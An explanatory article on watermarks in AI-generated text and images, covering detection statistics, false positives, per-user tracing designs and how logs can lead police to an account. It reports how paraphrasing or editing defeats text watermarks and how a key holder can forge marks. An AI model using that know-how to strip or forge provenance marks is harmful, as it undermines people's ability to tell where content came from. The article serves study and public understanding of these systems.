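# AI provenance marks, user privacy and control of the detection key

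## How AI output is marked and what the detection key does

A provenance mark is a machine-readable sign of where a piece of content came from. Companies that run AI systems (providers) now put such marks in the text, images, audio and video their systems produce, partly because the European Union's AI Act has required it since August 2, 2026. A mark that lets the public check whether a machine made something may also let someone trace it to the user who requested it. For marks hidden in the content itself, checking requires a number called the detection key, and whoever holds it decides who can check.

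### Four ways to establish origin

A newspaper that receives an anonymous memo has four ways to check whether a chatbot wrote it. They differ in what the checker needs to have.

The memo may contain a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in the content itself. In text, the signal is a slight pattern in the choice of words that no reader would notice. Finding it requires a detector, a program that tests content with the detection key. The signal survives copying and pasting because it is in the words.

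If the memo arrived as a file, it may carry signed metadata, which the software that made the file attaches to record how it was made. A cryptographic signature exposes tampering. The main format is Content Credentials, under the open C2PA standard. Reading it requires no secret key, so the newspaper could do this alone. But the metadata is easily lost, because a screenshot or a change of format removes it and a passage pasted into an email leaves it behind.

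The provider could also search its stored outputs for the memo. This works even if the memo carries no mark, but only while the provider keeps copies, and only the provider can do it.

Last, the newspaper could run the memo through software such as Pangram or GPTZero, which guesses from style whether AI wrote it. These programs are trained on large collections of human and machine writing and need no detection key. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives overuse of "quietly" as one of the tells they can detect. The programs perform well in many settings, but *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they come with no guarantee about how often they mistake human writing for AI output.

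Researchers classify methods of identifying AI output in different ways. The Google DeepMind team behind SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark, separated stored-output search, after-the-fact detection and watermarking. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) objects that this confuses when a mark enters the content with which step of the process is being described. For privacy, the useful distinction is whether a check requires the provider's cooperation. Anyone can run a style classifier or read Content Credentials, but a stored-output search and, usually, a watermark check go through the provider.

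### Choosing words with a key

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every candidate token a probability, and the software ordinarily uses a random number to choose among them. A text watermark changes where that random number comes from. Anthropic compares this to a board game whose players use successive digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows pi can check afterwards whether the players used it.

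Gumbel-max, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, is the easiest scheme to follow. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) set it out in full in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* A function takes the key, the last few tokens and a candidate word, and returns a score r between 0 and 1. The scores look random without the key, but anyone who has it can recompute them. For each candidate, the software calculates r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that candidate, and picks the one with the largest result.

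In a sentence that begins "The minister declined to", the model might give "comment" a probability of 0.5, "answer" 0.3 and "elaborate" 0.2, and the key might yield scores of 0.40, 0.80 and 0.15. Raising each score to the power of 1 divided by the word's probability gives 0.40² = 0.16 for "comment", 0.80^3.33 ≈ 0.48 for "answer" and 0.15⁵, almost 0, for "elaborate". The model writes "answer" because it has the highest result. If one of the preceding words had been different, all three scores would have changed and the model might have written "comment".

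The exponent 1/p preserves the model's probabilities. If r is uniform between 0 and 1, then −ln r follows an exponential distribution, which describes waiting times, and −ln(r)/p is the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. Picking the largest r^(1/p) is the same as picking the event that happens first, and each event happens first with probability proportional to its rate. The rates here add up to one, so over many keys "comment" is chosen half the time, which matches the model's probability for it.

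That equality holds over many keys. But under one fixed key, the same opening words always produce the same continuation, so a user who repeats a question gets the same answer. TextSeal, a variant from Meta, switches at random between two keys to restore some variety.

### The detection score

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the prompt or the model. For each token it recomputes r and adds −ln(1 − r) to a running total. This term is small when r is middling and large when r is close to 1. The word "answer" above contributes −ln(0.2), or about 1.6.

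In text written without the key, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so −ln(1 − r) has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. So n tokens of unmarked text score about n, with a standard deviation of √n. Milis and colleagues give the exact distribution as a Gamma distribution with parameters n and 1. Marked text scores higher because the software favoured tokens with a high r.

By chance, a 400-token passage would score about 400, with a standard deviation of 20. A score of 520 is six standard deviations above that. A bell curve would put the odds of scoring that high by chance at one in a billion. The Gamma distribution has a fatter upper tail and puts them at about one in fifty million, which is still low enough to rule out luck for most purposes.

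A marked token adds more to the detection score when the model had more choice. On average, a token that the model gave probability 1/2 adds 1.5, one with probability 1/4 adds about 2.1, and one with probability 1/10 adds about 2.9. A token with probability 1 adds exactly 1 on average, the same as an unmarked token, because the key could not affect the choice. Anthropic's example is a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia* where the next word has to be "Mathematica".

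This explains most of the method's weaknesses. Short texts are hard to detect because the surplus grows with n while the noise grows only with √n. The passage above averages 1.3 per token. At 100 tokens, that average gives a surplus of three standard deviations, but at 25 tokens it gives only one and a half, which is too weak to show that the text is marked. Factual text and code are also hard to detect because the model has less choice of tokens. If three quarters of the passage's 400 tokens had been forced, the score would have been near 430, again a surplus of only one and a half standard deviations.

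When someone asks Claude to correct only the grammar in a finished essay, nearly all the words remain the writer's own. Twenty corrections worth 2 points each would raise a 400-token essay's score from 400 to 420, well within the range of chance. Anthropic accepts that light proofreading may leave too little of the mark to detect, but a translation by Claude carries the full mark because Claude chose every word.

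User edits also weaken the signal. Each score depends on the preceding tokens, so replacing one token spoils its own score and those of the next few. With scores that depend on three preceding tokens, changing a quarter of the text at random leaves about a third of the tokens (0.75⁴) scoring as marked, and the example falls from 520 to about 438. Smaller edits have much less effect. Milis and colleagues tested texts of around 360 tokens with a strict threshold. Random edits to 10% of the words defeated a single-key Gumbel-max watermark in 1.5% of cases, while having another language model rephrase the whole text defeated it in 70%.

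### SynthID-Text and textGrain

Anthropic and Google both use SynthID-Text, which replaces the r^(1/p) rule with a tournament. As *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes it, the software draws several candidate tokens from the model's own distribution and gives each a pseudorandom value that depends on the key and the preceding tokens. It then compares the candidates in rounds, advancing those with higher values, and puts the winner in the text. More rounds make a stronger mark. If the model is nearly certain of the next token, all the candidates are the same and the tournament changes nothing. The simplest detector recomputes the values for a whole text and takes their mean.

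Users complained in August 2026 that such marks would spoil Claude's writing and especially its code. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two models whose weights anyone can download. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than a change of random seed. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three points and had no measurable effect on the other's, while detection was little better than guessing. These results suggest that the watermark does little harm to quality but is a poor way to police AI-written code. However, they apply to the published method, and nobody outside the two companies can inspect the settings they use.

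OpenAI's marking scheme, textGrain, sorts the vocabulary into blocks and caps how much the key can bias the choice between them, so some randomness remains even when the key is fixed. Detection again uses a sum of −ln(1 − r) terms.

This restraint makes the watermark harder to detect, as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) worked out for long texts in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. Suppose that in a text of n tokens, the share still carrying the mark after editing shrinks like n^(−a), and the model's freedom of choice shrinks like n^(−b). A Gumbel-max watermark remains detectable as long as 2a + b is below 1, while textGrain in its basic form requires a + b below 1/2. For unedited text, where a is zero, Gumbel-max is therefore detectable for b below 1, but textGrain only for b below 1/2. The two methods differ in this way when the model has little choice, and the difference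 disappears when it has plenty.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported OpenAI's own measurements of its detector. At a false positive target of 1%, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics. The article also reported that detection dropped to 17% after 25% of the words in a text were changed.

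### False positives and the single key

The false positive rate is the share of unmarked content that a detector wrongly reports as marked. The provider sets it by choosing a score threshold. For a 400-token text under Gumbel-max, a threshold of roughly 448 gives a 1% rate. Even if the detector achieves that rate in practice, a university that ran 10,000 honest essays through it would wrongly flag about a hundred.

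The advertised false positive rate may not hold. The calculation treats the scores as random, which is true when averaging over all possible keys, but a provider draws one key and uses it on everything. Dao and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary scheme in which 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag 10% of it. The average rate is 1%, as advertised, but a provider that drew a bad key would wrongly flag ten times as many people. A key could be bad because it assigns high scores to stock phrases that thousands of writers use.

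Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys per scheme at an advertised false positive rate of 1%. With textGrain, which they rebuilt from OpenAI's technical report, the average stayed near 1%, but some keys had much higher rates. The version of SynthID-Text that they believe Google deploys uses a learned score and sets its threshold from a sample of unmarked text, so the guarantee holds only for text that resembles the sample. On Python code, every key they tried missed the 1% target. In the worst cases across the text and image watermarks they studied, the false positive rate exceeded 40%.

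Their remedy is to require more evidence. Under Gumbel-max, a 1% target becomes a threshold of 0.005 × 0.005, or one in 40,000, which gives 99.5% confidence that the key drawn has a real false positive rate of at most 0.5%. For 400 tokens, the score needed to flag a text rises from about 448 to about 486. The passage that scored 520 would still be flagged, but one that scored 460 would not. The correction does not work for detectors like the deployed SynthID-Text, whose guarantee rests on a sample. Dao and colleagues would not use that kind of detector to accuse individuals, which seems right given their numbers.

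### One bit or many

All the text schemes so far are zero-bit watermarks, meaning the detector reports only "present" or "absent". Identifying the provider requires knowing whose key produced the match. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as a model number or, with enough bits, an account number.

An image watermark can carry a message. Stable Signature adjusts the last stage of an image generator so that every picture it makes contains a fixed string of bits, which a detector can read back. The detector tests a picture by counting how many bits match the expected string. With 48 bits, an unmarked picture would match on about 24 by chance, and a match on 45 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. If the string is the same for every customer, the mark works as a zero-bit watermark. But 32 bits are enough to give each of four billion accounts a different string, and the picture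 would look the same either way.

### What carries a mark in late 2026

Text watermarking spread quickly. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) found a text watermark at Google but none at Anthropic, and reported that OpenAI had developed one but not released it. The AI Act's marking duty took effect in August 2026, and a code of practice that the providers signed calls for a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. At 200 tokens, one in five of OpenAI's psychology passages still goes undetected.

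| Provider | Text | Images | Audio and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SynthID-Text variant, worldwide, no opt-out | Content Credentials on supported files | No watermark listed |
| Google | SynthID-Text in the Gemini apps since 2024 | SynthID and Content Credentials | SynthID and Content Credentials |
| OpenAI | textGrain for ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; optional for API customers | SynthID and Content Credentials | SynthID on audio |

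Anthropic goes furthest in marking text. Its support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermarks on all its current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 to Haiku 5.5, and on older ones as far back as Opus 3, including when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. On six of the older models, the mark may fail if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Anthropic says it applies the mark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

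*Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which OpenAI published on October 5, 2026, describes a phased rollout of text marking. Over the following weeks, ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, began to mark eligible text in the EU. Elsewhere, the text mark stays off unless an API customer (a developer who builds on OpenAI's models) turns it on. OpenAI's image and audio marks are not limited by region.

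Google's marks on pictures, video and songs are older and more numerous. In August 2026, Google let users remove the visible watermark from Gemini's output but kept the hidden SynthID signal and the C2PA metadata. Digital Pakistan put the number of items with a SynthID mark at over 10 billion. OpenAI, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA have also adopted SynthID.

Access to checking is much less even than marking. Anyone can upload a picture or a sound clip to OpenAI's public tool, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page describes how to check them through Gemini, Search or Chrome. For text, OpenAI and Anthropic let only approved organisations use their detectors. Stellman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that, as a result, most people who read or write Claude's text cannot test it for the mark.

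### What the mark records about the user

In its August 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that the watermark "carries no identifying information" and cannot be traced to a person, an organisation or a chat, and that neither the mark nor the key would let anyone recover information about the user. The key can be used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text, and a positive result cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. OpenAI similarly says that its text detector reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and does not reveal the user or the conversation.

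The published SynthID-Text method supports Anthropic's assurance, since nothing about the user goes into the scores. But the method doesn't specify how many keys a provider uses. Nemecek and colleagues note that a provider that gave each customer a separate key could trace a text to a customer by trying the keys until one matched. The text itself would contain no extra information, and no outside test could distinguish this from using a single key for everybody. They say only an independent audit of the keys could confirm or refute either Anthropic's assurance or users' suspicion that the mark enables surveillance.

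## Marks that identify an individual user

The two ways to make a watermark identify a user directly are to give each account its own key and to write an account number into the mark. Researchers have built working versions of both, so it is possible to work out what each would require and how often it would identify the wrong person.

### An account number inside the mark

A 30-bit mark has about 1.07 billion possible values, enough to give each of a billion accounts its own. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) reported in *SynthID-Image* that SynthID-O, the version of Google's image watermark available to partner companies, carries 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image.

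A blog post, brand's *Spymarks, not Watermarks* (2026), notes that 136 bits can hold a 64-bit database identifier and leave 72 bits for error correction. It says the signal can therefore lead to a user's name, address and political party. The arithmetic is right, and an account number would fit, but this does not show that anyone stores one there.

Google has described the payload less specifically. Gowal and colleagues describe it as a way to tell generative models apart, and to tell customers apart when several companies use the same watermarking service. They also mention serving different "users", without saying whether that means individual account holders. OpenAI, whose images also carry SynthID, says that its public check does not identify who created the content, but the payload could hold more than the check reports. The blog post makes the same accusation about text, with a sketch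 in which eight word choices encode the number 173. But the published SynthID-Text is a zero-bit watermark, so it cannot encode a number.

Researchers often treat identifying the user as an ordinary function of a watermark. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role and Future of AIGC Watermarking* (AIGC is AI-generated content), include a "user-specific message" in their formal definition. *TRACEMARK* (2026) describes a watermark for image-editing services that traces an edited picture to the customer who requested the edit, in registries of up to 500 users.

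Thirty bits would be too few for a dependable system. They allow 1.07 billion numbers, so a billion accounts would use 93% of them. A program that read 30 bits from an unmarked photograph would then nearly always identify a real customer, and a single damaged bit would usually change one customer's number into another's. Extra bits solve this by leaving most strings unassigned. If a billion accounts had random 136-bit strings, a new random string would match one of them less than once in 10^31 tries. SynthID-Image adds another safeguard by testing for the watermark's presence separately from reading the payload.

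Spare bits can also be used to correct errors. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of alteration, such as cropping, rotation and noise, and recovered 99.59% of payload bits on average. When they combined alterations at the harshest settings, they recovered 89.46%. If errors hit each bit independently, a 30-bit account number would survive intact 88% of the time at the average rate but only 3.5% of the time at the harshest settings. Storing each bit three times and taking a majority vote would use 90 of the 136 bits and raise the 3.5% to about 39%, and a more efficient error-correcting code would raise it further.

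Text has much less room for a message. To embed one, the software uses the message to choose which key, or which division of the vocabulary, to apply to each word. *PersonaMark* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that embeds 32 bits this way but becomes much less accurate as the message gets longer.

The loss follows from the detection score in the previous section, where a 400-token passage averaged 1.3 per token against 1.0 by chance. Spreading thirty bits over that passage leaves about 13 tokens for each bit. To decide whether a bit is 0 or 1, the detector compares two scores that differ by about 4 on average, with noise of about 5. It would get roughly 78% of the bits right, and all thirty right in less than one in a thousand passages. With a text ten times as long, it would recover all thirty about 80% of the time. So a payload can easily identify the person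 who generated a picture, but without clever coding it would rarely identify the person behind a one-page memo.

### A key for each account

The per-user design depends on a key mapping, a list of which key belongs to which account. To trace a text, the provider tries every key and looks up the account whose key produces a high score.

Anthropic's August post refers throughout to one key. If one key serves everybody, there is no list to consult.

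Zhang and colleagues built a version of the per-user design that works on whole sentences. Their software drafts several candidates for the next sentence and extracts the grammatical structure of each. A function that depends on the user's ID assigns each structure a zero or a one, and the software keeps only a sentence whose structure gets a one. Every sentence in the finished text therefore gets a one from that user's function, while only about half do from another user's.

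The chance that another user's function matches all 20 sentences of a text is one in 2^20, or about one in a million, so among a million accounts about one innocent user would match by chance. With 30 sentences, the chance of any innocent match falls to about one in a thousand. Identifying one account out of a million takes at least 20 bits of evidence, whether the mark encodes an account number as a payload or the detector checks the text against every user's function.

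Testing a text against every user's key is slow. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) rejects this method for routine detection because ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users. Testing one 400-token text against that many keys takes 72 billion score calculations, too many for a spam filter to do for every message. But a graphics card can compute billions of simple hashes a second, so an investigator could test a single text in minutes. The amount of computation protects people from routine mass screening and gives almost no protection to someone a key holder already wants to find.

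### Detect and Trace

Cohen and colleagues wanted tracing that would work at scale. Their example is a romance scam run by a chatbot. The victims will not check for watermarks, and a bot banned from one platform will move to another, but a mark that revealed the scammer's account would let the model's provider cut off that account.

A multi-user watermarking scheme can be defined as four functions. *KeyGen* produces a secret key. *Wat* takes a user and a prompt and returns marked text. *Detect* takes a text and returns yes or no. *Trace* takes a text and returns a list of accused users, which may be empty. For consistency, Trace must return an empty list whenever Detect returns no.

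Because Detect is separate from Trace, a newspaper could in principle learn that a memo came from a chatbot without learning whose account produced it. But in this definition both functions take the same secret key, so anyone who holds the key can run both. The separation therefore protects users only if the provider keeps the key and answers queries itself.

Cohen and colleagues construct a scheme that identifies one of 180 million users by testing 56 keys instead of one key per user. With that many users, an account number needs 28 bits. The provider draws two keys for each bit position, one for 0 and one for 1. As the model writes, the software picks a random bit position for each stretch of text (a "block") and marks the block with the key for the user's digit at that position. The detector finds which key of each pair is present and reads off the account number.

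Tracing a user takes more text than detecting the mark. Detect needs only one recognisable block, but Trace needs blocks for all 28 positions. Because the positions come up at random, covering all of them takes about 110 blocks on average, and about 220 for a 99% chance. Fewer blocks are enough if a few positions can be missing. A short extract might therefore show that a chatbot wrote it, but not which user requested it.

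Collusion makes tracing harder. Suppose three people each use ChatGPT to draft part of a legal brief and then mix the results. The combined text holds digits from three account numbers, and reading them naively could produce the number of an uninvolved fourth person. Cohen and colleagues borrow a solution from film distributors, who embed a different codeword in each reviewer's advance copy, one letter per scene. The codewords form a *fingerprinting code*, which means that a copy spliced together from several reviewers' copies can still be traced to at least one of them.

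If a group of up to c users produces a text containing enough blocks from their combined outputs, Trace provably identifies at least one member and nobody outside the group, except with negligible probability. This holds even if the users edit the blocks moderately and adjust their prompts as they go. Trace cannot guarantee identifying every member, since the group could submit one member's output unchanged.

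The number of blocks needed grows with c² log²(c) log(n), where c is the number of colluders and n is the number of users. Adding users increases this number only slightly, but tracing ten colluders takes about 275 times as much text as tracing two. The fingerprinting code also has very large constants, and tracing a group requires checking each user in turn, so the search is slow again.

The main theorems of Cohen and colleagues assume an underlying watermark whose output no efficient test can distinguish from unmarked text. SynthID-Text does not meet this assumption, because under a fixed key its repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike. Cohen and colleagues also have results for weaker watermarks, but with less robust tracing. Their work shows that tracing users at scale is possible in theory, but not how well any deployed system could do it.

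### What key holders and outsiders could identify

*Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) tests how well ordinary zero-bit watermarks identify users when each user has a separate key. The paper uses "monitoring primitive" to mean a building block for following people's activity. It distinguishes an internal observer, who can run the detectors and holds the key mapping, from an external observer, who has neither and learns from outputs whose source is already public. A police force that obtains the keys and the mapping counts as internal.

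The experiments tested twelve watermarks, nine (including SynthID-Text) on text from the model Qwen2.5-14B and three on images from Stable Diffusion v2.1. Up to 16 simulated users, called entities, each had their own key. All entities answered prompts from the same pool, so that subject matter could not identify anyone.

The internal observer picked the key with the highest score and accepted it only if the score passed that key's threshold, which let through 1% of outputs made under other keys. A wrong pick and a refusal to pick both counted as failures. With 16 entities and 100 test outputs per entity, each of the twelve methods attributed at least 96% of outputs correctly. These watermarks encode no identity, so attribution depended entirely on the separate keys.

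The external observer had a harder task, which Aremu and colleagues tested on one text watermark, KGW, and one image watermark, Tree-Ring. They trained standard classifiers on 100 to 4,000 labelled outputs per entity, then used them to identify the source of new outputs.

| Observer, with 16 entities | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the keys and the mapping | at least 96% | at least 96% |
| No keys, 4,000 labelled outputs per entity | 73.0% (KGW) | 91.0% (Tree-Ring) |
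| Guessing | 6.25% | 6.25% |

With the least training data, the text classifier was right 11.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. With the most training data, the correct entity was among its top three choices 90.0% of the time.

Aremu and colleagues found that accuracy at telling 16 entities apart fell to near chance when they removed the watermark, and also when they kept it but gave every entity the same key. A shared key therefore removes what the watermark reveals about individual users, but it does not make them anonymous. Real people differ in topic and habit, and a common pool of prompts hides those differences.

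An outsider could plausibly learn a KGW watermark. KGW uses the key to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words and raises the probability of the favoured ones. In the configuration tested, the division depended only on the preceding token, so each user's text would contain slightly too many of certain word pairs, and those pairs would differ between users. Thousands of documents make such preferences visible. SynthID-Text, in the configuration Nemecek and colleagues believe providers use, leaves the model's probabilities for any single response unchanged. Aremu and colleagues expect watermarks of this general kind to be harder for outsiders to learn, but did not test this.

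Other choices also helped the outsider. The Tree-Ring entities differed in the shape, radius and channel of the embedded pattern as well as its random seed, which probably made them easier to tell apart than users of one uniform system would be. Nobody paraphrased the text or edited the images before the test. Producing 4,000 labelled outputs would take about eleven years at one a day, and that is far more than most people publish under their own name. A company posting generated product descriptions or an automated news account could reach that number.

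In a separate test, the classifier had to pick out one target's texts from those of 15 other entities. It flagged all 100 of the target's texts and wrongly flagged 48 of the other 1,500 (3.2%). If one text in a thousand on a forum came from the target, the classifier would flag about 32 texts by others for every one by the target. Such results could provide leads but would be poor evidence against any particular person.

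I put much more weight on the internal result, because the 96% figure held across twelve different designs, than on the external figures, which come from two watermarks under favourable conditions. But an experiment with 16 keys cannot show what happens with millions.

### False matches across many keys

A detector with a 1% false positive rate that tests one unmarked text against 1,000 keys will produce about ten wrong matches on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of no wrong matches is about one in 23,000, and even the 16 keys in the experiment would match an unmarked text to somebody about 15% of the time.

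*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, states that the probability of a false accusation rises with the number of users. If each key has false positive rate f and the keys err independently, the chance of at least one false match among N keys is 1 − (1 − f)^N. When N × f is much smaller than 1, this chance is close to N × f, which is an upper limit even if the errors are not independent.

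Suppose a provider checks an unmarked text against a million accounts and wants at most a 1% chance of accusing anyone. If f is the false positive rate per account, 1,000,000 × f must be at most 0.01, so f can be at most one in 100 million. At the usual rate of 1%, the same search would match about 10,000 innocent accounts.

A stricter false-positive rate requires a higher score. Under Gumbel-max, a 400-token text needs about 448 to pass at 1% and about 523 to pass at one in 100 million. The passage in the previous section that scored 520 would be very strong evidence if tested against a single key, but it would just miss the threshold for a search through a million keys. The table shows how long a text with that passage's average of 1.3 per token must be to have about an even chance of passing.

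| Accounts searched | False positive rate needed per key | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 70 tokens |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 240 tokens |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | about 420 tokens |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | about 600 tokens |

Each thousandfold increase in accounts adds only about 180 tokens to the text needed to identify a user. Tracing one person among a billion would therefore be feasible from a lightly edited page or two of prose, but much harder from a paragraph. Per-user keys also need less text than the simple 30-bit payload, which took roughly 4,000 tokens, because every token counts towards a single decision rather than towards just one of 30 bits.

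Picking the highest-scoring key can still identify the wrong user when there are many keys. In a 400-token text marked for one user, the right key would score about 520, and the best of 15 wrong keys would score about 430 by chance. The best of a million wrong keys would score about 500. That is only 20 points below the right key, or about one standard deviation, so the search would sometimes name the wrong person. In an unmarked text, every key is wrong but one will still score highest, so only the threshold can prevent a false match.

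These figures are for checking one text. A platform that checked a million unmarked texts a day against a million keys, with a 1% chance of a wrong match for each text, would wrongly accuse someone about 10,000 times a day. To limit wrong matches to about one every hundred days, the platform would need a rate of one in 100 trillion for each comparison of a text with a key.

False matches would fall unevenly on users. Dao and colleagues found that some keys have far higher false positive rates than others. If a provider uses one key for all accounts, a bad key does a little harm to many writers, but if each account has its own key, the customer with a bad one would repeatedly be matched to texts by strangers. An investigator who did not know about bad keys could easily mistake those repeated matches for corroboration.

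A provider could test each key on human writing and discard those with the most false positives, but confirming a false-positive rate of one in 100 million would take hundreds of millions of samples per key. For most text watermarks, the theoretical rate also assumes that the scores are independent of one another, which is why Dao and colleagues describe the guarantee as approximate. A small error in that assumption matters little at a rate of 1%, but it could matter a great deal at one in 100 million.

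### Granularity, persistence and access

Aremu and colleagues want providers to disclose three settings that determine how much per-user marks reveal: how many people share a key, how long the same people keep it, and who can run the detectors and see the mapping between keys and users. Of these settings, they have tested only the shared-key control as a safeguard.

When users share a key, each has a larger anonymity set, the group of people who could have made the content given what the observer knows. With 1,000 keys for a million accounts, a match narrows the source to about 1,000 accounts. A match still reveals which group the user belongs to. If the provider gave each corporate customer its own key, the mark in a leaked memo could trace it to one company's staff, and a search of the company's records might then identify the author.

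Frequent key changes hamper outsiders. If keys changed monthly, an external observer who needed 4,000 labelled outputs would have to collect about 130 a day. The changes don't stop a provider that keeps its old mappings from tracing texts, because it can test a text against last year's keys as easily as today's. Deleting the old mappings ends the provider's ability to trace texts through the keys.

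Reshuffling the groups can even make an author easier to identify. Suppose the provider assigns the million accounts to 1,000 new groups each month and keeps the records. If someone publishes two texts under one pseudonym in different months, only about one other account is likely to have been in both matching groups. A third text from another month would almost always leave only the author. With stable groups, all three texts would match the same group of about 1,000 accounts.

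Limiting access to a detector controls who can trace text, but not how they use that ability. Anthropic offers its text detector in private preview to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some business customers. With one key shared across accounts, they can learn only that Claude was probably involved. If every account had its own key, they could also learn which account matched, provided the service returned the account rather than a plain yes.

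Access to the keys themselves is more serious. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that anyone who holds the key for most current watermarks can also produce text that carries the mark. A forger can use a shared key to make text appear to come from the provider's model, or a per-user key to make it appear to come from a particular customer.

Aremu and colleagues argue that a traceable mark adds something even though the provider already logs which account made each request. Those logs stay with the provider and cover only requests to its own service, whereas a mark goes wherever the text goes, and anyone with the detectors and the mapping from marks to users can read it. I think this is right about third parties but weaker about the provider, which can often search its stored chats for the text.

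A second reply is that such marks are meant for tracing. Aremu and colleagues accept a single authorised trace in an abuse investigation but object to repeated tracing, since an authority that keeps the keys after the case closes can go on attributing everything the same accounts publish.

Their controls also suggest a partial test of how a provider assigns keys, although Nemecek and colleagues hold that no outsider can tell one key from many. A researcher could open several accounts, run the same prompts through each and train a classifier to tell the outputs apart. If the classifier did clearly better than chance, with the model and settings held equal, separate keys would be the likely explanation. A failure would be much weaker evidence of a shared key, because the watermark might leave no traces that a classifier can learn, or the provider might use separate keys only for accounts that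 interest it.

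## How a mark with no user data still leads to an account

A watermark that contains no user data can still lead to the user's name. Suppose a mayor receives an anonymous 400-word threat drafted with Claude. The police run it through Anthropic's detector, which finds the watermark, and they get a warrant for Anthropic's records. Anthropic searches its stored chats for the text and finds the conversation that produced it. That conversation belongs to an account with an email address, perhaps a payment card, and a record of the IP addresses the user connected from. The police can then take those details to a bank or an internet provider to get a name.

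Anthropic's assurance that neither the watermark nor its key reveals anything about a user would remain true at every step. The police would identify the user from the logs, and would use the mark only to learn which company's logs to request.

### What the mark adds

The first known US federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, which became public in October 2025, involved no watermark. Homeland Security agents wanted to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that carried child sexual abuse material. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes how the administrator told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared specific prompts and replies. According to Cybersecurity News, one prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and one reply was a poem in praise of "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald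 Trump. The warrant asked OpenAI for data on the account behind them, including its other conversations, names, email addresses, internet address logs and payment details, and OpenAI returned a spreadsheet.

That suspect had named the provider himself. With an anonymous threat, a watermark match could identify the provider and give a judge reason to believe that this company, not a competitor, held the evidence. Police who knew only that a text read like a chatbot's would have to guess the provider or send demands to several companies in turn. The mark saves effort and may make a warrant easier to obtain, but an investigator with a good guess can manage without it.

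How much a mark helps police depends on the provider. Anthropic marks text worldwide and lets law enforcement apply for access to its detector. OpenAI marks ChatGPT text only in the EU and limits its text detector to research, academic and similar institutions, which seems to exclude police.

Pictures are easier to trace, since anyone can check them for marks. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a developer guide to its checking service, shows a sample result with the model and the time of generation to the second. The time comes from the file's signed metadata and is blank in the watermark's entry. The guide warns developers not to infer an account from a result, and an outsider could not. But the time would greatly narrow a search by the provider. If OpenAI made ten million pictures a day, only about 116 on average would share a given second.

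### Finding a passage in the logs

If the threat was sent exactly as Claude wrote it, a plain text search can find it in the logs. Fifty consecutive words would nearly always match only one conversation. Suppose the model had only one possible choice for half of those words and an even choice between two candidates for each of the rest. Another user who typed the same prompt would then get the same passage about once in 33 million tries (2^25). Watermarking with a fixed key raises that chance somewhat, so a very common request could lead to several accounts.

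Paraphrasing defeats a plain search. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed a looser one, which they intended as a way for providers to detect their own text. The provider turns every output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores it. To test a text, it computes the text's vector y′ and compares that with each stored vector yᵢ:

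score = max over i of (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|)

The score is the cosine of the angle between y′ and the closest stored vector, so an unaltered output scores 1 and a paraphrase scores less. The service reports a match if the score passes a threshold. Krishna and colleagues got better results with BM25, an older search-engine method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

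"Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense" (2023) tested watermark detection and a search of stored answers on text from three language models, after a paraphrasing model had reworded and reordered it. At a false positive rate of 1%, the KGW watermark was still detectable in 55.8% of the most heavily paraphrased answers from GPT-2 XL, while a BM25 search through 3,000 stored answers caught 97.8% of them. With 15 million stored outputs, the search caught 97.3% of paraphrases in a collection that imitated old books and 80.4% in one that imitated Wikipedia. It found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when extracts were 20 words long, and its accuracy levelled off at around 50 words.

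Repeated paraphrasing weakens the method. According to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), five rounds can cut the accuracy of such searches by 75%, though it is unclear how much of the original meaning survives.

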